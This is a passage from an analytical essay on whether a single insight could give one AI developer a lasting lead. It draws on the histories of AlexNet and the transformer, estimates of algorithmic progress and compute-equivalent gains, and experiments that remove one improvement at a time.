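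He adds that the field has far more researchers than it used to, and that the computing hardware already exists. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up. But a laboratory that believed in a new method in 2030 could use it in an enormous training run almost immediately.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also suggests why such a change might look smooth from outside. New paradigms have let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with scale. While language models still improve with scale, the leading laboratories have little reason to risk anything else. If those gains stop, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try existing proposals, and then progress resuming from where it left off at about the old rate.

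The argument about timing is a good one. Even if general AI needs a new idea, it doesn't follow that general AI is far away. Lindy's Law is a crude guide, since it uses no information about AI, but it is hard to see why a sceptic should be much more confident than it allows.

The argument for smooth progress is weaker. A new method will have to show promise before a laboratory spends a fortune on it, which favours a gradual switch. But nothing guarantees that progress will then resume at the old rate. The sudden takeoff that Byrnes expects would be an exception to the smooth trend, and a short list of past landmarks can't rule it out. Even if Alexander is right that the trend is smooth, it could rest on large insights, as Moore's law did in Jim Keller's account.

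### Who believes in one ingredient and one owner

LeCun is about as firm as anyone in saying that language models lack something essential, but he rejects the idea that whoever discovers it would gain control. He told Fridman in 2024 that general AI would not arrive as an event in which somebody discovers a secret and turns on a machine, and he expects progress to be gradual.

| Person | What is missing | Is it one thing? | Could one team find it and keep it? |
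|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models learned from sensory data | One overall design with several parts | No |
| Sutton | Continual learning from experience | One central gap, though language models are only a quarter of intelligence | Not part of the argument |
| Patel | Sample efficiency and learning on the job | Two closely related gaps | Not part of the argument |
| Sutskever | Reliable generalisation | Nearly | For a time, perhaps |
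| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | No, a combination of approaches | Not part of the argument |
| Chollet | Efficient acquisition of new skills | One ability, which may need several methods | Not part of the argument |

Sutskever comes closest to holding all three claims. He told Patel that he has views about how to get human-like generalisation but can't discuss them freely, as one would expect if he thought an idea was worth keeping secret. He also said that if one company succeeded, the others would not know how, but they would know that something different was possible and would try to work out what it was. The first company would then have a head start of unknown length, and on Byrnes's forecast even a short one could be enough.

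One commenter on the sample-efficiency essay thought somebody could invent a working prototype of a better way of learning at any time, and developers could then scale it up to frontier models within a year. The commenter's example was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025. If a better way of learning spread like that, the missing ingredient would be real and very valuable, but no developer would have exclusive use of it for long.

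Patel gives a reason to doubt that a new learning algorithm, which he thinks AI lacks, would spread so easily. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and Patel attributes this to data driving most of the progress. A rival can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't get its training tricks or design details this way. If this is right, the race is close partly because progress has come mostly from data, and a new learning algorithm would be harder to copy.

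## AlexNet and image recognition after 2012

Deep learning became the leading approach to AI after the 2012 ImageNet contest. Every year from 2010, the organisers gave research teams about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested the teams' programs on new photographs. A program had five guesses at each photograph, and its error rate was the share for which all five were wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which relied on image features designed by hand.

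Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, at a time when most of their field expected little from neural networks. AlexNet is one of the best candidates for an example of a deep insight putting a small team far ahead.

### What went into AlexNet

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Its first layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Researchers had trained convolutional networks since the 1980s with backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each adjustable number in the network contributes to its errors. Backpropagation worked poorly for deep networks, which have many layers, and many researchers concluded that such networks were too hard to train.

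*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of the 2012 AlexNet paper with new comments, concludes that deep networks had mainly lacked labelled data and computing power. Both were available by 2012. Fei-Fei Li's group had paid online workers to label photographs for the ImageNet dataset, which held over 15 million images, whereas most earlier collections held tens of thousands. Demand from video games had produced cheap graphics chips that could also do a network's arithmetic quickly. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in Toronto, wrote fast software for these chips and trained AlexNet's 60 million parameters on two gaming cards in under a week.

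They also used several techniques to speed up training and to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones:

| Technique | What it does | Effect the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | Replace each artificial neuron's S-shaped response with max(0, x) | A small test network learned six times faster |
| Dropout | Switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step | Without it, substantial overfitting |
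| Cropping and flipping | Makes 2,048 variants of each training image | Without it, substantial overfitting |
| A second graphics card | Makes room for a larger network | Error 1.2 points lower |
| Response normalisation | Makes neighbouring filters compete | Error 1.2 points lower |
| Overlapping pooling | Summarises overlapping patches of the image | Error 0.3 points lower |
| Averaging five networks | Combines their predictions | Error 1.8 points lower |

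A single AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2%, eight points below the runner-up. The second graphics card, normalisation and pooling account for perhaps 2.7 of those points, so the network would probably have won without them. Most of the lead came from being able to train a large, deep network on so many images. That required all of the dataset, the chips, the neurons that trained faster and the protection against overfitting, so there is no good way to divide the credit among them.

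The training techniques mattered on their own. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques, including dropout and rectified linear units, to a network that Yann LeCun's group had built in 1989. The error rate fell by more than half with the same data and no extra computing power.

AlexNet mostly combined existing techniques. Hinton and a colleague had published on rectified linear units in 2010, and the team had introduced dropout with two others earlier in 2012. Another group had already described a network with a somewhat similar layout. The Toronto team stood out for its confidence that learning from examples would beat careful design by hand. Most vision researchers thought the opposite, and a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it used neural networks.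 In their 2017 comments, Krizhevsky and colleagues credit the ImageNet dataset with supplying the "essential missing ingredient", but every team in the contest had the same dataset.

Some of AlexNet's details soon mattered less. Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale during training, made dropout less important. But researchers kept the general recipe of large, deep networks trained on graphics chips with a lot of labelled data.

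### How big the jump was

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning*, list the winning error rates up to 2015, and ImageNet's official results give the figures for 2017:

| Year | Winner | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Fall since the previous winner listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | 33.6% | |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 31.0% | 9% |
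| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 26.2% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 7.3% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | No figure | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 2.48% | 37% |

AlexNet also had a version trained on extra images, which reached 15.3%.

AlexNet made the largest improvement in percentage points, accounting for 36% of the fall in the winning error rate from 28.2% to 2.25%. But an error rate gets harder to reduce by a whole point as it approaches zero, so proportional falls are a fairer comparison. On a logarithmic scale, AlexNet accounts for 18% of the progress, GoogLeNet for 22% and ResNet for 25%, which makes AlexNet the first of several large steps. Progress also sped up with AlexNet. The winning error rate fell by 9% in the year before it and by about a third a year from 2011 to 2017.

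ResNet comes closer than AlexNet to being a single idea. Before it, adding layers beyond a certain point made networks worse even on their own training images. In one test, a network with 56 layers made more training errors than one with 20. ResNet's designers, at Microsoft, added shortcuts that carry the input of each small group of layers past the group and add it to the group's output:

output = x + F(x)

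Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. The layers then have to learn only a correction to x, and a group of layers that isn't needed can leave x almost unchanged. This let the team train a network with 152 layers, when most leading networks had between 16 and 30. The error rate nearly halved, but *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* reports that the winning entry combined several networks, so the shortcuts cannot account for all of the improvement. The error rate was also lower than the roughly 5% that a trained person manages, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

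AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of its survey of technological jumps, assumes a straight-line trend through the winning error rates of 2010 and 2011. The error rate fell by 2.4 points between those years, so AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement equaled about four years of progress. It took one year, which put AlexNet three years ahead of the trend. The same calculation gives four years with the logarithm of the error rate and six with its reciprocal. AI Impacts considers these two measures more plausible than the raw error rate, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. None of the three results reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

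This finding is fragile because it rests on only two earlier contests. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.5% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been about fifteen years ahead on the raw error rate. Hand-designed methods may also have been nearing their limit, since the best such entry in 2012 was slightly worse than the 2011 winner. From 2010 to 2012, the best hand-designed error rate fell by an average of only one percentage point a year. AlexNet was almost ten years ahead of that trend, or about thirteen on the logarithmic scale. The organisers had changed some of the categories between contests, which may explain part of the apparent stall. It is safer to conclude that nobody can tell whether AlexNet was a ten-year jump than to conclude that it wasn't.

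### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

Falling error rates reflect both better methods and bigger computers. To separate the two, Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image networks and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020). By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

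The record improved in five steps. GoogLeNet cut the compute needed by a factor of 4.3, and four later networks cut it further by factors of about 2.6, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet accounted for 39% of the total reduction. The steps were uneven, but none dominated, and each new network combined several ideas.

The contribution of each idea is harder to measure. The inventors of batch normalisation reported that it cut the compute needed to match the accuracy of Inception, a version of GoogLeNet, by a factor of 14. Multiplying this by GoogLeNet's 4.3 gives 60, more than the whole 44-fold gain, so such figures can't be treated as independent. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalisation from a later record-setting network, they couldn't get the network to learn at all. ResNet never held the efficiency record, despite its success in the contest, but later record-setters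 used its shortcuts, so a list of record-setting networks understates what that idea contributed.

The 44-fold figure also depends on how it was measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. More importantly, the count starts with AlexNet, so it is good evidence about the refinements that followed but does not measure AlexNet's own advance. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the first system to reach a new level may represent a gain of 100-fold or more over scaling up what came before, though they did not measure this for AlexNet.

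Erdil and Besiroglu took a different approach and fitted a formula to the published results of more than a hundred image networks:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

P is the share of images that a network gets right on its first guess, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. C and D are effective compute and effective data, on logarithmic scales. Each rises with the amount actually used and with the year of publication, which stands in for better algorithms. The credit each factor gets depends on the order in which the improvements are added, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over every possible order.

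Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to a 50-layer ResNet to algorithms and 35% to compute, since both networks trained on the same amount of data. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger recent network, they attribute 42% to algorithms, 44% to compute and 15% to data. Algorithms therefore mattered most in the early years, while compute and data accounted for more of the later improvement. They also estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same performance every nine months, with a wide 95% range of 4 to 25 months.

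This halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, partly because they measured progress at AlexNet's accuracy, which is low. By Erdil and Besiroglu's method, the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halves about every eight months, while the compute needed for 88% halves in less than a month. Old methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any method that does reach it appears to reduce the compute needed enormously.

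Erdil and Besiroglu's formula cannot show whether the improvements came in large or small pieces, because they assumed that algorithms improve at a constant rate. They made this assumption because they had too few networks from the early years to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that progress was steady.

### What happened to the lead

AlexNet's methods spread within a year. The organisers' history of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), records 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. A team from Oxford had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 using hand-designed features. In 2013 it added a network similar to AlexNet, and its error rate fell to 15.2%.

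AlexNet was easy to copy because Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their software and anyone could buy the hardware. Even the short description of their entry, which ImageNet posted with the 2012 results, mentioned the graphics chips, the faster neurons and dropout. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, a group at Berkeley rebuilt AlexNet almost exactly and released its version publicly. The 2013 winner, Matthew Zeiler of the start-up Clarifai, trained a network of about the same size for ten days on a single graphics chip. He had chosen a better design by using a new method for visualising what each layer responds to.

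In 2012 the runner-up made 1.6 times as many errors as the winner. In 2013, 2014 and 2017 it made only about 1.1 times as many, although the winners were improving quickly. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who created AlexNet, were not on the winning team in 2013, 2014 or 2015. Google's winning team in 2014 included Yangqing Jia, who had worked on Berkeley's copy of AlexNet a year earlier, and Pierre Sermanet, from a rival 2013 entry at New York University. By 2017 Krizhevsky and Hinton worked at Google and Sutskever at OpenAI, so AlexNet's success did not hurt their careers, but it gave Toronto no lasting lead in image recognition.

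This fits Hanson's expectation that rivals catch up, but conditions were very favorable to them. AlexNet's developers were academics who wanted other people to use their work. A firm that kept the method secret might have led for longer, though probably not for many years, because rivals already had the dataset and could buy the chips. They would also have known to try neural networks once they heard that one had won by ten points.

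## The transformer as a test case

In June 2017 a team of eight published the transformer, a new kind of neural network they had developed at Google. Nearly every leading language model now uses some version of it, and the T in ChatGPT stands for transformer. Like AlexNet, the transformer came from a small group that told everyone how it worked, but its developers worked for a company that could have kept it secret.

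### From recurrence to attention

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary, which is a list of numbers:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the word at position t, and h_t is the summary after that word. The summary has a fixed size, so information about early words tends to fade in a long sentence. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), introduced in 1997, reduce this problem with learned gates that control how much of the old summary carries over at each step.

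LSTMs still have to process words in order, so the network can't compute the summary at word 50 until it has computed the previous 49. This makes it harder to fully use graphics chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. Developers can use more of a chip's capacity by processing many sentences at the same time, but memory limits how many, especially when the sentences are long.

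Attention lets a network use any word directly instead of relying on the summary. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to get a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write this as:

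Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole sentence, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. In "The cat hid because it was scared", the network can learn to give "cat" a high weight when processing "it".

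The original transformer does this eight times in each layer, with different learned queries, keys and values, and then passes each word through a small ordinary network. Averaging ignores word order, so the transformer also adds information about each word's position. A layer's output for one word doesn't depend on its output for any other, so a chip can process the whole sentence at once. During training, it can process the whole translation at once too, because the correct translation is already available and the network only has to hide later words from earlier positions. After training, the transformer still writes its translation one word at a time.

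Attention compares every word with every other, which takes roughly n²d operations for n words, where d is now the length of the list of numbers that represents each word. A recurrent layer takes roughly nd². With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-word document. In much of the later work on rival designs, researchers try to avoid this extra arithmetic for long documents.

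### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English. They used BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. Their paper compares it with earlier systems:

| System | German score | French score | Compute for German (FLOPs) | Compute for French (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, recurrent | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3×10^19 | 1.4×10^20 |
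| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6×10^18 | 1.5×10^20 |
| Mixture of experts, recurrent | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0×10^19 | 1.2×10^20 |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7×10^19 | 1.2×10^21 |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3×10^18 | 3.3×10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3×10^19 | 2.3×10^19 |

The small transformer trained in 12 hours on eight graphics chips. It beat the best earlier result for German translation with 1/23 of the compute, but for French it did worse than all the earlier systems listed. The big transformer trained in three and a half days and beat all of those systems in both languages. For French, it used about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single network.

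The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The text of *Attention Is All You Need* gives the French score as 41.0, while its abstract in the conference proceedings gives 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) retrained the big transformer for *The Best of Both Worlds*, scored it more strictly, and got 27.9 for German and 40.7 for French. Depending on the figures used, the improvement over the best earlier single network was 1.5 to 2.4 points in German and 0.2 to 1.2 in French, which is less impressive than the saving in compute.

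### How much of it was new

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to recurrent translation systems in 2014. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) reported in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* that attention raised scores for translation between English and German by up to 5.0 points over similar systems without it. That is more than twice the transformer's improvement, although the starting systems were weaker.

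By 2016, researchers were using self-attention, in which the words of one text attend to each other, for tasks such as reading comprehension. Jakob Uszkoreit, who later proposed the transformer, helped build one of these systems in 2016 that had no recurrent network. The transformer's shortcuts around each layer came from ResNet, and its layer normalisation, a relative of batch normalisation, dated from 2016. Convolutional translators such as ConvS2S had already dropped recurrence so that training could run in parallel.

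Vaswani and colleagues contributed several attention heads working at once, the scaling by √d, and above all the decision to build a whole translator from attention and simple feed-forward layers. In a review of *Attention is All you Need* (2017) on the website of NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer found none of the techniques "strikingly novel in themselves", but considered it a major achievement to combine them and work out the details that made them perform as well as LSTMs.

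In *How Much Attention Do You Need?* (2018), Tobias Domhan of Amazon took a recurrent English-to-German translator and added the transformer's parts one by one, except for self-attention. The translator's score rose from 23.8 to 26.7, while a full transformer scored 27.6. The added parts therefore closed about three quarters of the gap, and most of that gain came from feed-forward layers and from giving every layer of the translator access to the source sentence. But 23.8 was a low starting point. A more standard recurrent system scored 25.5, and from that baseline the added parts closed a little over half the gap.

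Chen and colleagues at Google went further, giving a recurrent translator multiple attention heads, layer normalisation and better training methods. It scored 28.5 in German and 41.0 in French, slightly better than the big transformer on both. Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, two of the transformer's inventors, worked on the recurrent model.

The recurrent system needed about 10% fewer operations per sentence than the big transformer, but each chip processed only 30 sentence pairs a second, compared with 50 for the transformer. Chen and colleagues made up the time by using 32 chips instead of 16. In translation, the main lasting advantage of dropping recurrence was therefore better use of the hardware. This was modest in 2018 but became much more valuable as developers began spending thousands of times more on training.

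### What Google gained

Google published the code along with the paper and filed provisional patents, mainly as a defence. Researchers elsewhere were trying to reproduce the results before the conference. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, who knew the team from his time at Google, suggested that Alec Radford work on the idea. OpenAI released the first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the paper appeared. Google began using transformers in its translation service the same year. It released its language model BERT in October and started using it in search in 2019.

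By mid-2023, other firms had used the transformer to build models at least as large as Google's. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced which company had introduced each technique used in the ten largest publicly documented language models. Developers had adopted Google's techniques about three times as often as OpenAI's. But OpenAI had done the largest known training run, using about three times as much compute for GPT-4 as Google used for PaLM 2. Anthropic, founded only in 2021, had trained Claude 2 with more than half the compute of PaLM 2.

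All eight inventors had also left Google by early 2024. Seven had founded companies, including the AI developers Cohere and Character.AI, and Łukasz Kaiser had joined OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*, Google got Shazeer back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, and Shazeer then helped lead work on Google's Gemini models. Shazeer left again in June 2026 to join OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) counts this as one of two prominent departures from Google DeepMind in a week.

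Google invented the transformer and profited from it through better products. But Google had no lasting lead in using it, and OpenAI was the first to build a hugely popular product on it.

### If Google had kept it secret

Other translation models were already close to the transformer in 2017. Facebook's ConvS2S, published a month earlier, had parallel training, attention in every decoder layer and information about word positions. When Domhan added the transformer's remaining parts to a convolutional network, it scored 26.9, only 0.7 points behind the transformer. Bahdanau has said that someone else would soon have discovered the 2014 attention mechanism even if its inventors had never worked on deep learning. Other groups were independently developing similar mechanisms at the time.

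The transformer's own history suggests a longer delay. Uszkoreit began to think about self-attention around 2014, but most of his colleagues on the 2016 system preferred to apply what they had rather than develop the idea further. The first translation models only matched the best LSTMs. They improved greatly after Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project, joined, and rewrote the code. The NIPS reviewer, who tried to rebuild the system, had to take many settings from the code because the paper left them out. The reviewer also found that a simple training method that works for LSTMs seemed to fail, so a rival with the right idea but the wrong settings might have given up.

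The more rival teams there were, the sooner one of them would probably have found a working version. If three teams each had a 20% chance per year, the chance that at least one would succeed within two years would be 74%. With ten teams, it would be 99%. Nobody knows the true figures, but since nearly all the parts were public and several large laboratories wanted faster training, one to three years seems a reasonable guess for how long it would have taken.

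A head start of that length might not have helped Google much. Google understood the transformer as well as anyone, and Uszkoreit later said it could probably have had something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020, but it did not build one. If Google had kept the transformer secret, it would also have missed the improvements that outsiders made. A company today would probably use such an idea faster and guard it more closely, so 2017 is a poor guide to how long a secret would last now.

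### Other routes to the same place

The independent researcher Stephen Merity asked what would have happened if nobody had published the transformer. Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, built an LSTM with a single attention head and trained it in about a day on one graphics chip. The test was to predict the text of Wikipedia pages, with performance measured in bits per character, where lower is better:

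| Model | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM without attention | 1.33 |
| Merity's LSTM with one attention head | 1.08 |
| 12-layer transformer | 1.11 |
| 64-layer transformer | 1.06 |
| Best transformer listed | 0.99 |

Merity argued that the field might have developed differently if it had put as much effort into LSTMs as into transformers. The experiment makes this plausible for small models, but attention accounts for almost all of the improvement over the plain LSTM. Merity also borrowed a feed-forward layer from the transformer, so the result doesn't show what researchers would have built without the transformer. The training text was only 90 million characters long, far too little to show how the designs compare at the scale of modern language models.

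Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer's advantage over plain LSTMs grew with compute. They tested a standard LSTM from before 2017 and left out newer versions, so their results show how far the field had moved from old practice rather than how well the best recurrent networks could do.

Newer recurrent designs avoid the old bottleneck. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a running summary, but they update it in a way that allows training on a whole text in parallel. Instead of comparing every pair of words, linear attention uses a summary of fixed size, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. In 2025 Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and colleagues reported that a modern version called xLSTM needed less compute than a transformer to predict text equally accurately.

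Several developers now mix the approaches. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use linear attention in about three quarters of their layers and full attention in the rest. Moonshot reported that its hybrid did better than an ordinary transformer trained in the same way, and could generate text up to six times faster with very long texts. MiniMax used a hybrid for its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2 later in 2025, because its hybrids had done worse on multi-step reasoning problems.

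Most of these comparisons come from people promoting their own designs, who have reason to tune those designs more carefully than the transformers they test against. Still, the comparisons make it unlikely that the transformer was the only way to train large language models. Parallel training seems to have been essential, but there was more than one way to get it. Some full attention seems useful, since even the hybrids keep it, but attention was published three years before the transformer.

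### Size, suddenness, exclusivity and visibility

The transformer was a large advance. It improved translation moderately, but its advantage over older networks grew as developers used more compute, and the field reorganised around the design. It also worked on other tasks with little adjustment. For example, when Vaswani and colleagues trained it to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, it did better than all but two of the earlier systems they listed.

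The transformer's improvement was not sudden by the usual measures. Between September 2016 and January 2017, the best German translation score for a single network rose by 1.4 points. At that rate, the transformer's improvement equaled four to seven months of progress, and it arrived after five. Two earlier scores make a very short trend, but they don't suggest that the transformer jumped years ahead. Its wider effects took longer, since ChatGPT appeared more than five years after the paper.

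Google had almost no exclusive hold on the transformer, because it published the design. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a published insight spreads, but weak evidence of how long a firm could have kept the transformer to itself.

People saw part of the transformer's value at once. A NIPS reviewer called the work "already the talk of the community", and researchers crowded around the team's poster at the conference until security closed the session. But few expected the transformer to become the basis of general-purpose AI. Around the time of publication, Shazeer proposed that Google abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead, and even Kaiser, one of its co-inventors, thought the idea ridiculous.

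Yudkowsky's side can fairly claim that a few people found a compact design that worked across many domains, and that most experts didn't foresee how much it would be able to do. Nothing in the trend in translation scores indicated what the design would do at a much larger scale. This is a problem for anyone who expects to foresee important advances by extrapolating trends.

Hanson can point out that nearly all the parts were public, that much of the improvement in translation came from parts other than self-attention, and that a rival was building on the design within a year. The history fits Christiano's expectations best. A weaker version came first, the finished design was at first only a somewhat better translator, and a large industry grew around it before it changed much outside AI.

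## How much one insight is worth, and why that depends on scale

A two-point gain in translation and a ten-point gain in image recognition have no common unit, so researchers often compare advances by the compute they save. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. If an older method, called the reference algorithm, needs 10^21 FLOPs and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is ten. A developer who alone has the new method is in much the same position as one with ten times as many chips as its rivals. The 44-fold saving in image recognition from 2012 to 2019 was a compute-equivalent gain measured against AlexNet.

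### Why a gain can grow with compute

Part of a language model's loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of compute. Suppose it equals A·C^−a for the old method and B·C^−b for the new one, where C is the training compute. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with a smaller amount C′ when:

B·C′^−b = A·C^−a

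Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1−a/b)

If a and b are equal, the last factor is 1 and the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with C. For example, if a is three quarters of b and the two methods do equally well at 10^15 FLOPs, the gain is 10 at 10^19 FLOPs and 100 at 10^23. Someone who tested the new method at 10^15 FLOPs would see no reason to switch, and at 10^14 they would find it worse.

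Here C is the old method's compute. In terms of the new method's compute, C′, the gain grows as C′^(b/a−1), which is a larger exponent for the same pair of curves. A gain quoted "at 10^22 FLOPs" can therefore mean two different things, depending on whether the old or the new method used that compute.

### Estimates from published models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, using Wikipedia articles and an older text collection, the Penn Treebank. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. They assumed that this yearly increase was constant and used it to represent better methods and data. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to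 14.3 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold.

That total is very uncertain. Halving every 8.4 months for nine years gives about 7,400-fold, and reaching 22,000-fold would require a halving time of 7.5 months. The ends of the 95% range for the halving time give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold over the same period. The researchers also note that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

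Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by comparing 103 transformers with 127 other models. They found that the transformer typically cut reducible loss by 4.6%, which was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (95% range 3.3 to 45.7). On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress.

A gain that grows quickly with compute could hardly have shown up in this comparison, because the formula used the same percentage cut in loss for transformers at every scale. The estimated gain rises only from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOPs to 7.2-fold at 10^25. Ho and colleagues warn that their extrapolation neglects scale dependence, and that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. They also found that formulas whose exponents change over time fitted the data about as well as their preferred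 formula.

Another problem is that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias estimates of progress in either direction. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to data, and the estimate is too low. If good methods let developers manage with less data, the estimate is too high. In one simulation with a moderate correlation between method quality and data use, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation was positive and 93% when it was negative.

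Whitfill also noted that Ho and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.04 for how strongly extra data reduces loss, while controlled experiments had found 0.37. Taken at face value, this gap means the estimated rate of progress is nine times too high, and the halving time should be over six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the correction is probably much too large. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves out the irreducible part of the loss, which makes the effects of data and time both look smaller. But the rate of progress is the ratio of the two, so much of the error cancels. Ho and colleagues report that putting the missing term back made little difference to the halving time.

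Later estimates vary even more. A 2026 review in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found figures ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One common method is to find a newer model that matches an older one with less compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which by this method would imply a 244-million-fold (5^12) gain per year. The review's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

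At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, yet the two designs are not that different. The review suggests that better training data explains much of the gain, and that a few methods whose gains grow with compute explain much of the rest. Records of published models are poorly suited to testing the second idea. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, had too few starting models at different scales to check whether gains depend on compute. Experiments can test this better because researchers can change one method at a time and choose how much compute to use.

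### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss:

| Improvement | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block, not after | Where the network steadies its internal signals | 1.87 |
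| AdamW in place of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | How the network represents word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | How artificial neurons respond to their input | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | The formula for steadying the signals | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05 |

These look like the many small improvements that Hanson expects, but together they saved less compute than their separate gains implied. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by undoing changes to the neurons, normalisation, position encoding and schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less.

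Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer fit it, so this test would overstate the value of modern engines. The same problem arose with batch normalisation in image recognition, where the gain measured separately was too large to fit into the total. They also found that reported gains were usually larger in the papers introducing a technique than in later comparisons. A long list of published improvements can therefore make progress look more granular than it was, because many of them partly replace one another.

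### LSTMs, transformers and how to divide a budget

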